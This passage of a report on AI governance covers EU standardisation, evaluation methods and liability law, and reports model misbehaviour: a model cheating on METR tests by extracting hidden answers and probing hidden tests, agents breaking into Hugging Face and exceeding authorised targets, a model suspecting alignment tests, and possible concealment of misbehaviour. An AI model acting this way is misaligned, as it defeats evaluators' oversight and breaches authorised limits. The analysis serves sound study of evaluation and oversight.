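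A company with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, doesn't get the presumption either. The Commission found that the standard's aims and definitions didn't match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Companies may therefore find two European standards on related subjects, only one of which counts for Article 17.

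### The other requested standards

The ETUC newsletter gives the position of each draft in December 2025, four months after the original deadline.

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Experts were reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry due to open on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry due to open on 11 February 2026 |
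| Datasets | First working draft due by early 2026, with more contributors needed |
| Bias | First working draft due by early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Full rewrite after the Commission's review |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry due to open by February 2026 |

By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently cited none of these. On 2 December, Arthur Cox was still reporting EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard, and CEN-CENELEC had said that support for risk management, cybersecurity and logging was still to come. The maker of the CV program could therefore rely on a presumption for its quality management system, but not for the program's risks, data or accuracy.

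EN 18286 took nearly nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard would have to finish its enquiry by roughly mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the duties for hiring systems begin. The enquiry could end later if the standard skipped the formal vote, but would have to end earlier if the Commission's review were difficult. Companies would also need time to put the standard into practice.

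Under the new law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities must also treat an AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that act. The law requires the Commission to request standards that would help providers satisfy the AI Act and other product laws together. This should eventually spare the maker of an AI medical device from following two sets of instructions, but it gives the standards bodies more work.

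### The cost of a late standard and of an outdated one

When a standard is late, each company has to work out its own way to comply with the law and persuade others to accept it. For example, Smith reports that nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments under new cybersecurity rules until the EU harmonised a suitable standard, EN 18031, in 2025. Companies notice such costs quickly, complain about them, and stop paying them once the standard is available.

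Postponing the law spares companies this expense but leaves other people without protection. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the rules on hiring systems, and some will wait much longer, because systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under the Act only if the provider later makes significant changes to their design. A company could launch its CV program in November 2027 and keep selling it outside the high-risk rules as long as it made no such changes.

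An outdated standard causes less trouble for the companies that follow it. Suppose a bias standard tells providers to compare how often a program shortlists men and women, and the industry then moves from ranking CVs to interviewing applicants by voice. A program might mark down people with foreign accents and still pass. Its provider would keep the presumption that it complies with the Act, and an inspector who noticed the problem would have to prove that the program broke the law. Applicants might never find out why they were rejected.

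As in Morris and Shin's model, an outdated standard tends to lead companies to make the same mistake. The presumption of conformity adds to this by giving a company a legal reason to follow the standard even when its own engineers know better.

Companies notice when they have outgrown a standard. Cement producers outgrew EN 197-1, but its revision has been under way for more than a decade, and Smith writes that the industry had to pursue other approaches in the meantime.

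The October 2025 measures trade one of these costs for the other. For example, if 500 providers each spend an extra €30,000 for every year without a standard, publishing a year earlier saves them €15 million in total. But the rushed text might contain a flaw that does €5 million of harm a year. Publishing early is then worthwhile only if a corrected version appears within three years. If it takes six years, the flaw costs €30 million, twice what the providers saved.

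These figures are invented, but the Commission says a European standard does take about six years on average to produce. Its October 2026 proposal aims to cut this to four and would let companies use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is finished. If the revision in the example took four years, the flaw would still cost €5 million more than the early start had saved. JTC 21 has promised to begin preparing the next versions immediately after publication, and the case for skipping the vote depends heavily on whether it keeps that promise.

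## Safety evaluations as a shared measure

A company that follows a formal standard still has to test its product, and other people must be able to interpret the result. Suppose the maker of the CV program reports 90% on a fairness test and a competitor reports 85%. A buyer can conclude that the first program is fairer only if both companies ran the same test in the same way. Few formal AI standards specify such details yet, though ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI, may specify some.

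To get comparable results, testers need to use the same tasks, the same harness (the software and settings through which they run a model) and the same scoring rule. They also need to allow the same effort, such as time, money or number of attempts, and to know which version of each model they tested and what they could see of it. Most of this mattered less when a tester typed a question into a chatbot and judged the reply. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that models now use tools and work through many steps, so their performance also depends on the setup.

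### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 measures capability rather than safety, but safety testers face the same problems because developers tie many of their safety rules to capability thresholds.

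ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
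|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More reasoning usually helps Astra a great deal with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the other one. Someone who saw only the Standard results would not know that the benefit depends on the harness.

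Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 percentage points instead of 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the official setup understated Sol's abilities, so Sol would probably have scored higher with the other harness too.

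If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on such a test, Astra would need them under only one of the two harnesses. A developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards would prefer the harness that gave the lower score.

No single harness is right for every purpose. OpenAI recommends that testers start from the claim they want to support. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or the same few harnesses, for both. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably choose. To test whether safeguards work, they should attack the safeguards as hard as a real attacker would.

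OpenAI's argument is sound for safety evaluations, even though the company benefits when testers use setups that raise its scores. A criminal will use whichever harness works best, and a harness without important features could make a dangerous model look harmless. However, comparing two companies' best setups also measures how well their engineers build harnesses. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result and label them clearly, which seems the best answer as long as readers look at the labels.

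### Effort, cheating and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for computer attacks. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Such a result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens could not have known how far the score was below the model's limit.

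People can also misjudge danger from a success rate if they ignore the price of each attempt. Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at $900 each, and another in 5% at $20 each. The first costs $1,500 per success and the second $400. An attacker who can immediately tell whether an attack worked, and can try again without getting caught, should choose the model with the lower success rate.

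Scoring becomes difficult when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

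| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Two evaluators who agreed on everything except cheating could therefore publish figures for the same model that differed by a factor of 24.

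For example, if a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the 20 cheating attempts, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts changes the set of tasks, and in METR's case it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

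METR considered none of the three figures robust. Without a working test of its own, the independent evaluator had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared. From these, it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

Sol is not the only example. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

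The version tested matters most when a developer compares an old model with a new one. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in 0%. Readers need to know whether Astra also ran without safeguards, because if it had them, the comparison would partly measure the safeguards.

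A score of 0% also means little without the number of runs. If Astra never exceeded its target in 100 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A company that gave it 10,000 such tasks might see about 300 violations. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

The same score can mean different things depending on how much access the evaluator has to the model. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that in 52% of samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported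 the same scores with much more confidence.

### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have tried to settle some of these details by running tests together. UK AISI (2026) describes a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK coordinates it.

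The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The US government warned in its summary that small differences in method could affect the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, in February 2025, which covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Translation can make such results harder to compare. If a translator turns a casual English request for help with fraud into stiff, formal Korean, a change in the model's answer may come from the tone rather than the language.

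The third exercise tested agents, and its results appeared in July 2025. Participants divided the work into leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

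These exercises aimed to improve testing methods, and UK AISI describes the goal of the third as common best practices for testing agents. It makes sense to work on methods first. Suppose three institutes give the same agent the same 100 tasks. If it completes 40, 41 and 42 of them, the institutes have something close to a shared measure. If it completes 25, 40 and 60, some remaining difference between their tests is affecting the results. Perhaps one institute let the agent take 20 steps and another allowed 100. They can then change one setting at a time until they find the difference. An institute working alone would get only one score and might never suspect a problem.

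The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises don't include the United States, although it belongs to the network and many of the leading developers are American. The other nine members can still agree on a good method. But if the American institute tests the same models differently, developers will have two sets of government results to choose from.

### How a test wears out

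FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its hardest tier. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

The small size of the test makes this worse. That tier now has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points. Suppose one model would solve 95% of all such problems and another 99%. The expected gap of 4 points is hardly larger than its standard error of about 3.7, so the weaker model would often match or beat the stronger one, leaving the ranking ambiguous. A safety test of the same size could miss a fivefold difference in failure rates, such as 5% versus 1%.

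A test also becomes less useful when its answers leak into models' training data. If a fifth of the problems have leaked, a model that solves all of those but only half of the rest scores 60%. It ranks above a model that was trained on none of the problems and solves 55%. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, and found that leading models had been trained on some of them.

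In the same audit, OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem without having memorised the expected solutions could lose up to 16 points on these alone, while one that had memorised them could pass. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability. This required no tampering, and the faults became important only once models could solve most of the sound problems.

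In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The tier's scores of 5% in 2025 and 97.6% in 2026 therefore come from different sets of problems. Models have clearly improved anyway. Even if 42% of the tier's problems had been faulty, and the best model of 2025 had solved them all without getting credit, it would have solved only about half the tier.

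A safety test can stop working if models learn to recognise it. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less often, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A low score on a misbehaviour test could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and testers would need to look at the model's training and reasoning to tell which.

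OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. This partly conflicts with the purpose of a shared reference, because people can't check a test they haven't seen. ARC Prize uses both public games and a semi-private set. Publishing the method and a sample of tasks, while keeping the rest confidential, preserves much of the common knowledge without giving away the answers. When testers have to change the tasks, they can run older models on the new set, as METR did when it expanded its own, so that old and new models are compared on the same tasks.

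### Publishing the best of 27 scores

A company can also get a misleadingly good score on a sound test by taking it many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this problem on a website, now called LMArena, that ranks chatbots using visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous replies. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

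Every score from a limited number of votes contains some error. If a company tests several equally good variants whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will tend to exceed the true value by the following amounts.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

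If each score has a standard error of 10 rating points, the best of 27 will look about 20 points better than it is. On the site's chess-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against a rival. That is a small advantage, but the leading models on a ranking can be less than 20 points apart.

LMArena replied that its policy prevents a company from reporting its highest test score, because the site publishes a score only for the model that the company releases. It also objected that the study's simulation treated the variants as equally good. If one is better, picking it is a legitimate way to improve a product. In its view, no company was treated unfairly, because each could choose how many variants to submit.

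The reply answers part of the criticism. If the site calculates the final score only from votes cast after a company has chosen its variant, lucky errors in the private test don't inflate that score. If a quarter of the votes come from the private test, about a quarter of the inflation remains. The variants probably also differ in quality. If those differences are as large as the errors, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will be about 2.8 standard errors above the average, and half of that gap will come from real differences in quality.

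But even the half of the improvement that is real only means that visitors like the answers more. A company that tests 27 variants has an advantage over a company that tests one, because it can find the variant visitors like most, but the answers they like aren't always more accurate or safer.

The same statistics apply to safety tests, even though they don't involve votes. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves 5% of the time, and tests each version 200 times. A typical version will misbehave about ten times, but the best-scoring one will probably misbehave only about four times, an apparent rate of 2%. The developer could report this figure in good faith and still understate the true rate by more than half. It could avoid this mistake by testing the chosen version again and publishing the second result instead of the first, along with the number of versions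 it tried.

### Who runs the tests

Developers are in the best position to test their own models, because they know how they trained them and can test at any stage. They can also choose the tasks, the harness and which results to publish. OpenAI's 0% for Astra may well be accurate, but a competitor can't easily repeat OpenAI's own test. Developer-run tests therefore make a poor shared measure unless others can run them too.

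Government testers have no model to sell and can more easily handle dangerous information. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. But OpenAI had supplied those requests, so the government relied on the developer for part of the test.

Independent organisations can test several companies in the same way, which matters more for a shared measure than the quality of any single report. But the companies control access. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that made its report subject to OpenAI's approval. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on information it hadn't published, and METR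 warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A test just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models internally, which outsiders can't examine if they receive only the finished model.

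### What came of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, leading developers signed a White House accord that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not explain how to carry it out. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

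The companies and the evaluators then had to negotiate over who controlled the reports. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

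Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry valuable secrets to a rival. But an evaluator may need details of how a company trained a model to explain why the model is dangerous. A company with the right to redact secrets can therefore remove the evidence for a finding without objecting to the finding itself.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

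OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Scope | Main limits on publication |
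|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
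| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's work is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much of a measure of their safety.

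Critics said that OpenAI had promised more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

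Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concluded that they fell short of the September pledge, which seems fair. The limits on conversations with employees could be especially harmful. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which warns readers without telling them what happened.

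The investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates why time and access matter. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, Reuters reports. They said that, apart from the redacted material, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. An evaluator can thus feel pressure to be tactful even when the company doesn't ask for it.

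Money can create a similar pressure. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so at least some evaluators can raise large sums without needing developers to pay them.

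As OpenAI says, the industry has no agreed standard for embedded evaluation, but several organisations have proposed one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their safety claims and let evaluators try to confirm or refute them. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions for an evaluation. If every evaluator did the same, readers could at least see where access differed.

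The nearest thing to a shared measure across companies is probably METR's early 2026 assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that such agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The companies' results will be easier to compare if they give METR similar access. If METR can read internal messages at one company but not at another, it may find more problems at the first simply because it could look in more places.

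## Liability rules and insurance as a shared measure of care

A finding that a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs doesn't settle whether its developer should have spent more on prevention. If the misbehaviour injures someone, a court may have to decide that. Developers who can predict what the court will expect can use it as a shared reference long before anyone sues, and insurers who can predict it can set premiums.

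### The Hand test

Lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if:

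B < P × L

If a precaution makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the drop in probability. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%. It prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so the developer has a duty to the people at risk to adopt it. A second safeguard that costs $2.5 million and cuts the chance from 2% to 1% prevents an expected loss of only $1 million, so the developer has no duty to adopt it. A court has to consider the two separately because together they cost $4.5 million and prevent only $4 million of expected loss, which would let a developer that had skipped both argue that they weren't worth the cost.

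The answer depends heavily on P. If the victim's expert thinks the first safeguard cuts the risk by three percentage points and the developer's expert thinks it cuts it by one, they reach opposite conclusions, and a new kind of AI system has no accident record to show who is right. Hand conceded in a later case that courts can seldom measure these quantities. Judges usually just tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

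Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The table compares the two rules for the first safeguard, assuming that every victim sues and that the court applies the Hand test correctly.

| | Cost of safeguard | Expected damages under negligence | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
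| With the safeguard | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

The safeguard saves the developer money under either rule. The advantage of strict liability is that the court doesn't have to work out how much care was enough, because the developer has a reason to do that itself. But both rules fail if victims rarely win or the developer can't pay. If only a third of victims recover their losses, skipping the safeguard costs the developer about $1.7 million in expected damages, which is less than the safeguard's price. Skipping it is also cheaper if the developer has only $30 million to lose.

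### How standards enter a lawsuit

A standard most often reaches a court as evidence of what careful companies do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that this already gives voluntary documents, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, potential legal weight in the United States. But it's hard to predict which document a court will choose. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that American courts usually turn to NIST's cybersecurity framework and rarely mention ISO 27001, an international standard to which many companies are certified.

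A standard can also set a minimum level of care. If a legislature makes the standard compulsory, many American courts treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself, provided that the rule aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Meeting the minimum doesn't normally protect a defendant from liability, because a reasonable company might have done more. Compliance is generally a defence only if a legislature has passed a law, known as a safe harbour, that makes it one.

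Without a safe harbour, a company can be held liable even if it follows its industry's usual practice. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in 1928 when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Other tugs had heard a weather warning by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receiver. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. He wrote that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

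Kierans and colleagues write that going without a radio was common practice. Hand's opinion doesn't quite support this. He found no settled practice, because one company equipped its tugs with receivers and the rest left it to their crews. So he didn't strictly need the rule the case is famous for to decide it. Later courts adopted the rule, although in medicine they have traditionally deferred more to what the profession does.

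The rule weakens one reason for AI developers to copy a poor standard. In Morris and Shin's model, companies relied too heavily on a shared reference because they wanted to match their rivals. A court that follows *The T.J. Hooper* will ask whether a longer test was worth its cost, even if the entire industry stopped after eight weeks. But the court asks this after the accident, when jurors may struggle to believe that the harm ever looked unlikely. A developer that made a sensible choice could still lose, and can't be sure in advance how much testing will be enough.

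### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 revised the EU's strict liability rule for defective products. The new version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, now counts as a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. They can't claim for discrimination alone or for purely financial loss. So if the CV program unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has to rely on discrimination law rather than the directive.

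A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people may reasonably expect. Suppose an AI system that controls a household boiler overheats it and starts a fire. The homeowner could hardly explain what went wrong inside the software, so the directive makes the case easier to prove. If the homeowner has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, which might include its safety tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the homeowner proves that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the homeowner may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

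The presumption about safety rules helps the victim when a product breaks one, which gives the rules a legal effect beyond fines, but a product that follows every rule isn't presumed safe. Departing from a harmonised standard isn't enough to trigger the presumption, because the victim would have to show that the product broke the underlying law. The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably count as such law, but the EU has postponed them, so victims must for now look for a breach of some other safety rule.

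A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Complying with an outdated standard doesn't prove this. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the industry's practices and safety standards. If researchers had published a way to detect the boiler fault, the manufacturer couldn't use the defence just because the standard test didn't include it. The revised directive also extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates, so an AI company that keeps updating its model must also keep up with the research.

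National parliaments must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new product liability act in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but this may not help the victim if an old statute plainly leaves out software.

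The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, it would also have let courts presume that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims over AI, including many that the product rules don't cover, therefore still depend on each country's law.

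### California's retreat from a safe harbour

California considered giving much stronger protection to developers who hired an outside certifier. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private organisations, chosen by the state's Attorney General, certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged their property, the developer would have had a complete defence unless its misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

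The committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear losses that weren't their fault. It also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the Attorney General couldn't have changed their plans. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

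By May 2025, the bill no longer offered a complete defence. Courts would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This probably helped developers less than it seems, because a victim who claims negligence has to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards. They eventually dropped the commission too.

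Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody is liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

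So outside certification gives a developer some evidence but doesn't protect it from liability. The new law may add little even as to evidence, since a court could probably have considered a good audit without it. The wording covers any audit, whatever the auditor found, so a victim could presumably rely on a damning report in the same way.

Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, that regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires for its AI systems. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who, as the company's employee in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The full text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the companies they audit no protection in court.

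AB 1405 may make an audit risky for a developer. The auditor's report must list each deficiency and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address it, and the auditor must keep the report for ten years. If a report recommends the $2 million safeguard, the developer ignores it, and the $100 million accident follows, the victim's lawyer could use the report as written evidence for half of the Hand test. A developer with no audit could claim that it hadn't known about the safeguard. This gives developers a good reason to fix what auditors find, but a cautious legal department might decide not to ask for a voluntary audit.

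### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois removes that choice for the largest developers. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

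The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary. Because each developer is audited against its own framework, one with a modest framework could pass while one with an ambitious framework fails. The audit is useful to a court as evidence of whether a developer followed its framework, but it doesn't establish whether the framework was adequate.

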